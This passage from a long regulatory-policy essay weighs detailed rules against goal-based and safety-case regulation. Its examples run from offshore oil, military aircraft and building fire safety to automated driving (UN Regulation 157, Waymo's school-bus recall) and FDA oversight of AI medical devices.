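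The causes of harm also stayed the same long enough for the rules to keep working. Steel of a given strength and thickness bears the same load today as it did in 1915. NHTSA's follow-up studies found that the effectiveness of seat belts, frontal air bags and stability control remained quite stable as cars changed. An engineer could also test a boiler plate or a car door on its own and learn most of what mattered. In the 737 MAX, the danger came from the interaction of a sensor, a program and a startled crew, and testing any one of them alone would not have revealed it.

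AI systems differ on each of these points, though not always for the worse. A faulty hiring tool may make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, which gives a regulator plenty of data. Regulators would have to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models without such a record, and a lesson from one model may not hold for the next. Testing a model alone may also miss how it behaves alongside other agents. However, like the boiler code, a rule against another break-in such as the one at Hugging Face would start from an accident that engineers could examine.

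## Whether goals and safety cases have done better than detailed rules

Offshore oil has had too few disasters to provide the kind of accident record that guided the boiler code. Platforms also differ a great deal, and how they can fail depends on the wells, weather and crews at each site. After disasters in the 1980s, Norway and the United Kingdom came to rely less on detailed rules and made operators show how they would control their own risks. The United States kept mostly detailed rules and added a similar requirement only in 2010.

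### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British part of the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. According to ETHW's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, the small leak caused the pipelines beneath the platform to fail and then the whole platform to collapse. The disaster killed 167 people.

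Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a two-year public inquiry. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, it found catastrophic failures in how risk was managed on the Piper Alpha platform. Cullen also criticised the government, whose inspectors had visited the platform but looked too superficially to notice that the system for telling one shift about another's maintenance work was failing. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was responsible for promoting oil production.

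Cullen recommended replacing the detailed rules with goals, as Norway had done after a rig capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people. Operators could then fit their safety systems to each platform. His other main proposal was a single offshore regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated workplaces on land. The government immediately accepted all 106 of his recommendations (Barrell, 1992).

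Cullen's criticisms don't all count against detailed rules. An inspector who overlooks a failing maintenance system when checking a platform against a list could also overlook it when checking a safety case. The reforms also changed the regulator, its expertise and its independence, so it is hard to tell how much the change in rules contributed.

The new regulations, which took effect in 1993, required each operator to submit a safety case for every installation, showing that it had an adequate system for managing safety and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Under the current regulations, operators must also consult workers' safety representatives, review the case thoroughly every five years and pay for the time HSE spends on it.

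Britain kept many detailed requirements. For example, HSE's guidance says a platform should normally have enough places in enclosed lifeboats for 150% of the people on board. Operators that follow the guidance comply with the law, and they have to justify using any other method. The National Academies found that operators often make their safety case by promising to follow detailed industry standards. The British system is therefore a poor test of whether safety cases could work without detailed rules.

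### Did British platforms become safer?

The best early evidence is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE took 13 installations whose operators had calculated each worker's annual risk of death before and after the improvements promised in their safety cases. It multiplied those risks by the number of workers, counting two crews for each installation because one is onshore while the other works.

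For example, a steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board, so 310 people worked there in turn. The operator put each worker's risk at 3.9 in 1,000 per year before the improvements and 0.83 in 1,000 afterwards:

310 × 0.0039 ≈ 1.2 expected deaths per year before

310 × 0.00083 ≈ 0.26 expected deaths per year after

Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The highest calculated risk, 5.2 in 1,000, was on a small installation that usually had nobody on board, and the planned work did not reduce that risk.

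This 70% is a forecast, based on risks that the operators and their contractors calculated themselves before they had finished all the work. The calculated risks also look high. If everyone offshore had faced the same average risk as the roughly 8% of the workforce employed on these 13 installations, about 50 people a year would have died before the improvements and about 15 a year afterwards. From 2007 to 2015, Britain recorded an average of 0.7 offshore deaths a year, excluding helicopter crashes. The comparison doesn't prove that the operators were wrong, because the sample contained some unusually old platforms and the calculations included transport accidents and rare disasters, but it is a good reason not to treat their calculations as accident data.

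HSE's records of its own reviews are more convincing. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 575 notes about problems that might prevent it from accepting a safety case, and another 13 about problems that would. Operators responded by fitting or modifying equipment, looking for hazards more rigorously and protecting escape routes better against fire. HSE had therefore found weaknesses that operators had left in the safety cases they submitted. The records don't show how many accidents these changes prevented.

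Other measures were making platforms safer before the government made the safety case rules in 1992. In 1989, it required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, a specific requirement aimed at the way the fire on Piper Alpha had spread. Operators estimated that they would have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, the year Cullen reported, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*.

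Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management. Nine said the new regulations had directly influenced it, and ten of the others said the main influence had been Cullen's report. Many companies had acted because they expected the regulations. HSE acknowledges it can't separate these causes precisely.

The companies spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the safety case rules by the end of 1995. Most managers supported the idea, but many complained about paperwork, including one whose company had to write separate cases for rigs of the same design. Of 1,102 offshore workers who answered a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so their confidence may have rested partly on a misunderstanding.

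Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 33 years since the regulations took effect. That is encouraging, but it says little about how much the rules achieved. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a disaster was 2% a year under the old rules and that the new ones halved it. The chance of 33 years without a disaster would be

0.98<sup>33</sup> ≈ 51% if the new rules had no effect

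0.99<sup>33</sup> ≈ 72% if they halved the risk

The clean record is only about 1.4 times as likely if the rules worked as if they didn't, so it is weak evidence that the rules, rather than luck, produced it.

Norway has tried to get around this problem with an index of warning events, such as gas leaks and losses of control over a well, weighted by how likely they are to lead to a major accident. The National Academies cite the Norwegian regulator's estimate that the risk of a major accident fell by about half over roughly a decade. If the weights are right, this is useful evidence that the industry was becoming safer. But Norway had abandoned its old approach long before that decade began, so the index can't show what the change of rules achieved.

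### The United States before and after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of a well. The resulting explosion killed 11 people, and an estimated 5 million barrels of oil escaped. American rules at the time covered many separate items of equipment and procedure. The presidential commission that investigated said hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not adequately address the risks of the industry's new technology.

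The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was not sealed. No federal rule required that test or explained how to carry it out, so a more detailed rule might have helped. The commission's criticism fairly describes a regulator that had fallen behind deepwater drilling, but it doesn't follow that drilling rules should be less detailed.

Federal officials had seen the weakness in their approach long before the accident. In the mid-1990s they began encouraging operators to set up safety management programmes voluntarily, and in 2006 they proposed to make them compulsory. They completed the rule in October 2010, six months after the explosion. This management-based rule now requires operators to analyse hazards, write down safe procedures, train staff, manage changes and investigate incidents, but it sets no target for accidents.

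As critics of these rules expect, some operators took more interest in documenting their programmes than in using them, and tended to adopt standard programmes instead of designing their own. The regulator first let operators audit themselves. When that proved insufficient, it required outside auditors, but it lacked the capacity to accredit them and gave that job to a centre run by the industry's main trade association.

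The government also reorganised the regulator, doubled its budget and moved the leasing of oil fields to a different agency. It kept most of the detailed rules and later added more, including a 2016 rule on controlling wells. A simple comparison of accidents before and after 2010 would combine the effects of all these changes. It would also overstate their benefits, because any period that starts just after a disaster will probably look safer than one that includes it.

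The British and American regulators also differ in staffing and methods. The American agency had about 250 inspectors and engineers for roughly 2,160 platforms and rigs. HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for around 320, more than three times as many people per installation. American inspectors usually spent a few hours on a platform and worked through a list, while British teams gave notice, stayed two or three days and talked to the crew. In 2015, British inspections and investigations found more than 750 problems but led to only 35 formal notices, because the teams usually worked with the operator to fix the problem.

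If British platforms are safer, closer supervision may explain it just as well as safety cases do. The two are hard to separate because a regulator needs expert staff to judge a safety case. A country that required safety cases without hiring those staff would leave out the more expensive part of the system.

### Why comparing deaths between countries settles little

The American average of nearly 4 deaths a year from 2009 to 2016 includes helicopter crashes, while Britain's average of 0.7 does not. In the North Sea, a helicopter crash off Scotland killed 16 people in April 2009 and another near Shetland killed four in August 2013. Including them raises the British average to about 2.9.

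The American figure depends almost as heavily on one event, since Deepwater Horizon accounts for about a third of the deaths. The ranking of the two countries also changes with the measure. Britain has fewer deaths per barrel of oil produced but more per installation, although a typical British platform has a much larger crew.

| Measure | United States, 2009–2016 | United Kingdom, 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
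| Deaths per year, as recorded | Nearly 4 | 0.7 |
| Deaths per year, adding British helicopter crashes | Nearly 4 | About 2.9 |
| The same, leaving out Deepwater Horizon | About 2.5 | About 2.9 |
| Recorded deaths per 1,000 installations per year | About 1.8 | About 2.2 |
| Recorded deaths per 100 million barrels of oil | About 0.7 | About 0.2 |

Leaving Deepwater Horizon out of a judgment of American safety would be wrong, because the rules exist mainly to prevent such disasters. But including it makes the result depend on whether a rare event happened to fall in the chosen years. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* describes the same effect in British data, where safety is normally good but major disasters have pushed up the death statistics. At 0.7 deaths a year, it would take about 240 years to reach the number killed in the Piper Alpha disaster.

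A better comparison would use deaths per hour worked, count the same kinds of accident and cover several decades. Even then, the countries would differ in water depth, weather, platform age and staffing.

### Nimrod and the safety case as paperwork

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that first flew in the 1960s. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe.

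The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led for the British government, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified this danger. The aircraft's manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, but handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's project team did not notice how much was missing, and the independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

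Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. This is a particular risk with old systems, but it could affect new ones too. An AI company that has already announced a release date has a similar reason to hope that its safety case will confirm that decision.

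The Review recommended changing safety cases rather than abandoning them. Haddon-Cave wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and he wanted the people who operated the equipment to do more of the writing. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" to remind those writing them to look for danger. These changes are sensible, but they would not have helped much if the adviser had still approved the work without checking it.

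The National Academies describe a similar habit in the offshore industry, where some people call it "pencil-whipping". A company writes extensive documents about its management system that have little to do with what its workers do. Some smaller firms got around such rules by moving hazardous chemicals to another site, so that the amount at their main site fell below the legal threshold for a safety plan. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the danger.

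### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Goal-based rules can fail even without elaborate paperwork. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced many detailed building requirements with a code that described the results a building should achieve. For example, outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damp or damage. Builders could use officially approved methods or persuade a certifier that another method would work.

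Over the following decade, thousands of new homes leaked and rotted. Many had flat plaster-like cladding, few or no eaves, and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding and could not easily get out. By the time owners saw the damage, the builder might have gone out of business.

Peter May examined the episode in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). The National Academies cite his work for the finding that enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators struggled to ensure performance. Everyone could agree that a wall should keep water out for many years, but an inspector had to decide on the day of the inspection whether a new kind of wall would.

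The outcome could be defined, because engineers could have tested the walls with sprayed water and measured how fast they dried. The code needed a test that could predict the outcome, and somebody competent to apply it. Changes to the timber standard and the use of private certifiers, who competed for builders' business, also contributed to the crisis. Builders were also changing their materials and designs, and the old rules might not have kept up. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a goal needs a reliable test, but weaker evidence that the old code would have prevented the leaks.

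### Grenfell Tower

England moved from detailed building rules to broad requirements in the 1980s. One required a building's outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The fire climbed the outside of the building in under half an hour and killed 72 people.

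The cladding panels were two thin sheets of aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry into the fire concluded in 2019 that the walls broke the legal requirement. Its final report, in September 2024, explained how so many professionals had allowed them.

The requirement left people to decide what was adequate, so most relied on the government's guidance. That guidance allowed panels on tall buildings if they achieved a certain rating in small-scale fire tests. The tests showed how flames affected a panel's surface, but not how its plastic core would burn once fire reached an edge or a joint. Another passage restricted combustible "filler" in the walls of tall buildings, but people in the industry disagreed about whether this covered a panel's core.

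A larger test for the government revealed the danger in 2001, when a full-scale wall with similar panels burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had manipulated tests and misled customers about their products, and it criticised the organisations that tested and certified the products. The local council's building inspectors then failed to examine the design properly.

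The vague, outcome-based regulation that people often blame for Grenfell did make it easier for each professional to assume that somebody else had judged the wall safe. But the most damaging part of the guidance was quite specific. It was a small-scale rating that designers could easily check but that measured the wrong thing. A detailed rule based on the same rating would have approved the same panels.

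A different detailed rule would probably have worked. In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats at least 18 metres high. An architect can apply the ban by checking a product's fire classification, without predicting how a whole wall will burn. The ban still depends on honest testing and uses height as a proxy for danger, so it did not cover a building of 17.9 metres.

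The Building Safety Act 2022 added a form of safety case for residential buildings that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys. The people responsible for such a building must assess the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire, take reasonable steps to control those risks, and explain both in a report that a new regulator can examine. These duties cover dangers that a ban on cladding cannot prevent, such as broken fire doors or a blocked staircase.

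The combination makes sense because the two rules rely on different kinds of knowledge. By 2018, it was widely known that plastic-filled cladding could turn a small fire into a disaster, so there was little reason to make each owner argue about it. Owners are better placed to know the condition of the doors and stairs in their own buildings. Fires like Grenfell's are rare, so it is too early to say how many lives the system will save.

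### What the best studies measured

Researchers can learn more about management-based rules where harm happens often. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied laws that 14 American states had adopted to reduce toxic pollution. The laws required factories to examine how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use or release less, but generally did not force them to carry out their plans.

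Bennear compared changes at factories in those states with changes at factories elsewhere, using records from about 31,000 plants. The comparison is important because pollution was falling across the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 80 in states without the laws and from 100 to 56 in states with them. Releases in the second group would be 30% lower than if they had followed the trend elsewhere:

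1 − (56 ÷ 80) = 30%

Bennear's estimate of the real effect was also about 30%. This is impressive for laws that mainly required planning, and it suggests that some managers had overlooked cheap ways to reduce pollution. The effect seems to have faded after about six years. The National Academies cite her study among research suggesting that such improvements are hard to sustain once planning becomes a paperwork exercise. Managers may also have dealt with the easy problems first.

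The study has some limits. The factories reported their own releases, and the states that adopted these laws may have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution, such as stronger public pressure. Pounds released are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a small amount of one chemical can be more dangerous than a large amount of another.

Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) studied the US Food and Drug Administration's 2001 safety rule for fruit and vegetable juice. It requires producers to work out where contamination could enter their process, monitor the steps that control it and correct any failures. Minor and Parrett estimated that the rule reduced illness from contaminated juice.

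Juice is a favourable case for this kind of rule because producers already knew how to kill the relevant bacteria, for example by heating the juice. The rule also requires treatment that reduces the most resistant harmful microbe likely to be present by a factor of 100,000, an exact outcome that a laboratory can test. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from planning and how much from that target. Juice outbreaks are also uncommon and doctors miss many cases, so a few large outbreaks can greatly change any estimate.

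Both studies support the view that making firms plan can reduce harm, at least for a time. But neither compares planning with a well-designed detailed rule. Bennear compared states that required planning with states that didn't. A state that banned the worst chemicals instead might have done better or worse than those that required planning.

They also concern harms that are easier to measure than the rare disasters for which people usually recommend this approach. Factories release chemicals every day, and a company can measure the amounts.

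### The comparison nobody has made

British and Norwegian officials, oil companies and union representatives all told the National Academies that the change of approach had reduced the risk of major accidents. Their agreement is some evidence that it did, especially because workers had at first worried that they wouldn't be able to judge the operators' plans. But the same people also admitted that they could not easily measure the effect, and most of them had helped build the system.

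Regulators' experience does not show that one design is better either. The US pipeline regulator introduced a broad management requirement about two decades ago and has since made it more detailed, because operators found it ambiguous and some had poor safety records. Small gas companies with few engineers preferred exact instructions, and the regulator helped develop a computer program they could use to write their plans. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators, which mostly oversee large multinational companies, have kept their management requirements general because they fear that more instructions would make operators take less responsibility.

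A fair test would compare similar firms under different rules with equally good inspectors, but existing evidence rarely allows such a close comparison. Many drilling contractors work in several countries, so a firm may already have a management system before a particular country requires one. Governments also tend to change the rules, the regulator and its budget together after a disaster. They could learn more by phasing in a new requirement in random order and comparing the number of near misses at firms that are and aren't yet covered.

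The National Academies concluded in 2018 that claims about the advantages of each type of rule were too often anecdotal. They found a lack of systematic research into how well each type works for different problems and under different conditions.

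## How sectoral rules work for AI in cars and medical devices

Cars and medical devices show what happens when an established regulator deals with a product that contains AI, though they don't allow a fair comparison of rule types either. A lane-keeping system and a program that looks for strokes on brain scans each have a defined task, so a regulator can say what counts as failure. Both industries also have public records of products that failed after people started using them.

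### A formula for motorways

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else but stays ready to take over. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

The regulation avoids many dangers by limiting where people can use the system. Drivers can switch it on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The United Nations' original *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) also capped the speed at 60 km/h, but the amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes on its own to reach a safer stopping place if the driver doesn't respond.

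Many other requirements are just as exact. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car in front. Under the original text, the system must tell the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

The regulation also specifies when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. The test uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. An inspector measures it when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The car must avoid a collision if

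time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

This applies only if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

Take a car travelling at 100 km/h when another cuts in at 64 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, which gives

10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.18 seconds

At that speed difference, 1.18 seconds corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead, the car must avoid hitting it. The formula amounts to assuming that the system takes 0.35 seconds to react, during which the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², which uses up another 8.3 metres. If the speed difference doubles, the required gap rises to about 40 metres.

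If the vehicle cuts in only 10 metres ahead, the formula doesn't require the car to avoid a collision, but the system must still try to reduce the danger. Under the original text, the system was expected to do at least as well in such cases as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The amended text acknowledges that a system may not always avoid a collision outside the listed conditions, but forbids the system from switching itself off.

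In the National Academies' terms, the formula requires a result and leaves the means open. Physics determines most of the formula, as it does for the boiler code, but countries still had to negotiate the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records that delegates were still discussing the formula's terms in February 2020, four months before they adopted the regulation.

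Carmakers have sold few cars with these systems, so there is too little accident data to show how many crashes the formula has prevented.

### Why cities needed a different approach

Most of the danger on a motorway comes from a few kinds of event: the car in front brakes, another car cuts in, or something blocks the lane. Regulators can write a requirement for each, but the list grew quickly once they allowed the automated system to change lanes. If another car is approaching from behind in the next lane, the system may not normally make that car brake harder than 3 m/s² and must leave a gap of at least the distance travelled in one second. Different figures apply in emergencies, and another set of assumptions applies when the sensors detect no approaching car.

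City streets add cyclists, junctions, roadworks and people who step out from behind parked vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the girl had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

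A formula like the one for cut-ins would apply too late here, because nobody could see the child until she emerged. The more important decision was how fast to drive past a double-parked vehicle near a school while children were arriving. A regulator could set a speed for that situation, another for playgrounds and another for parked ice-cream vans. Each rule would be reasonable, but the regulator would always have another situation to add.

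The UN's newer rules for autonomous vehicles require the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe. The UN adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version extends the system of mutual approvals behind Regulation 157. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries outside that system, such as the United States. It took roughly ten years to finalise, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

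The Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system and test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must also write a safety case for the entire driving task and keep monitoring the cars after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told delegates in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these duties than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

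These rules are too new to have an accident record. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the expected date for them to take effect, although Regulation 157 took seven months from adoption. Countries that supported the Global Technical Regulation also have to put it into their own law. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the rules as a beginning, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

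Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broad goal. The government must be satisfied that a self-driving car can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the system becomes responsible for how the car drives, so the person inside cannot be prosecuted for its driving while the system is in control. Hiding safety information from the regulator or falsifying it can be a crime.

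The Act leaves difficult technical questions for later, including how to measure careful and competent driving. The government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, but didn't expect the full system to operate until the second half of 2027. It will therefore be some time before anyone knows whether the Act prevents crashes.

The United States has no federal driving test that automated systems must pass. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet older equipment standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise several standards that assume a human driver, but those standards cover equipment such as wipers and gear displays.

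NHTSA's main powers over automated driving apply once the cars are on the road. The agency requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo told the agency about the crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Georgia has a similar rule, but on 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop sign extended from the bus's other side.

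A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA didn't learn of the incident through mandatory crash reports because the car hadn't hit anyone. The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document 19 similar violations.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

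Both instructions in the software were sensible, but they interacted dangerously after the update. Boeing's engineers had a comparable problem with the 737 MAX, where a changed program interacted badly with an unchanged sensor.

Lawmakers had foreseen this danger, and the rule would have prevented it if the cars had complied. Human drivers who pass a school bus are usually impatient or distracted, and a fine may change their habits. Waymo, by contrast, had no obvious reason to want its cars to break this law. But one update changed the behaviour of about 3,000 cars, and no federal rule required the company to show beforehand that they would still wait for school buses.

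General road testing would probably have missed the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA said the company's cars drove about 2 million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had about a 92% chance of producing no citations. The police don't catch every violation, so the true chance of missing the defect was probably lower. Staging a few hundred encounters with a school bus, in simulation or on a track, would have been a much better way to find it.

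Waymo changed the cars' software before it filed the recall. With the new version, installed between 5 and 17 November, the system no longer treated getting out of the way as more important than staying stopped. After Austin complained, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall created a public account of the defect and the remedy, and NHTSA could later examine whether the remedy had worked.

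Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reported in January 2026 that Waymo cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin after the update.

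At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus with flashing lights. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

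The November software fix could not have stopped that worker from giving the wrong answer. A rule to prevent this kind of error might require the car to stay stopped whenever its cameras detect flashing lights, whatever the remote worker says. That would have prevented the January violation, but it might leave cars stuck behind a parked bus when the software misreads its lights.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

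Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and points out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Its cars may be better, but the totals don't show this because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for human drivers in the same city.

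The explicit rule made the violations easy to recognise, though it didn't prevent them. School officials could count them from video without proving that the cars had driven dangerously. Under a general duty to drive safely, Waymo could have argued that its sensors could still detect children and that nobody had been hurt. It did tell NHTSA that the sensors remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses, but the cars had still broken the law.

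### How AI medical devices reach American patients

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market because they resemble an older device. Under the usual route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product has the same intended use as a device already legally on sale and is at least as safe and effective. Any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

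A device with no suitable predecessor faces a fuller review. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor reading the image. The manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at 10 clinics. Later products can use such a device as their point of comparison.

Clearance by resemblance is quick, lets the FDA reuse what it has learned, and saves companies from repeating expensive studies of well-understood technology. But small differences can add up. If a program finds 95% of tumours and each of the next five generations finds two percentage points fewer than the one before, the last will find only 85%, although every comparison looked close. The FDA can prevent this by asking for a fixed minimum performance as well as a comparison.

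Resemblance is also a weaker guide for AI than for something like a surgical clamp. Two programs can have the same purpose and similar designs but be trained on scans from different hospitals, and one may fail on patients whom the other diagnoses correctly. The FDA can in principle ask for test results to check this, but the 510(k) route doesn't generally require a prospective trial, in which researchers use the device on new patients and record what happens.

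Software also changes after clearance. Manufacturers would normally need a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and this requirement could discourage useful updates. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices at the end of 2024. TechTarget describes the guidance as non-binding recommendations.

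In a plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks. A plan for a program that detects strokes might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover an update that fails, or the use of the program for a different disease.

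This approach deals with two common objections to detailed rules, because the manufacturer supplies the technical knowledge and the rule allows for change from the start. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer must stay within its limits. A similar plan for Waymo could have allowed frequent updates as long as every release passed an agreed set of tests, though someone would still have had to think of including school buses in them.

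The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose an updated program's true detection rate for strokes is 88%, and the manufacturer tests it on 200 strokes. The program has more than a one in five chance of finding at least 180 by luck and so meeting the 90% minimum. As with resubmitted safety cases, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing. After three tests, each on new patients, it is about even, so a good plan has to limit the number of attempts.

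### What the recall study found

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in the journal JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They matched the devices with FDA recall records and searched the agency's public summaries for evidence of clinical testing.

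Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. The most common reason was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 events. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate in earlier research on all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

Devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. The odds are the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall. If manufacturers recalled 3% of tested devices, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean recalling about 8% of untested ones.

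This supports requiring better tests before sale, but it doesn't show that the missing tests caused the recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software or train its users more carefully. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. They may also sell to more hospitals, so more users could notice faults in their devices.

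The finding about early recalls needs some caution too. Many AI devices were too new to have had late recalls, which inflates the share of early ones. The study also counted each combination of device and recall number separately, so one device could contribute many events. The study estimates that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall.

A recall doesn't always mean that the AI made a mistake or that a patient was harmed. Some of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. But the study excluded ordinary updates, which manufacturers can use to correct a fault without labeling the fix a recall. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

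One of the researchers, Tinglong Dai, proposed two remedies in Optometry Times (2025). The FDA could require proper human studies before sale, or grant approvals that expire unless the manufacturer shows that the product works. Expiring approvals would get useful devices to patients sooner and give companies a strong reason to collect evidence. But patients would bear the risk until that evidence was in, so these approvals make most sense where a doctor can easily catch a mistake. Requiring human studies before sale seems clearly better for a program that makes a diagnosis on its own.

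### Generative AI and the limits of intended use

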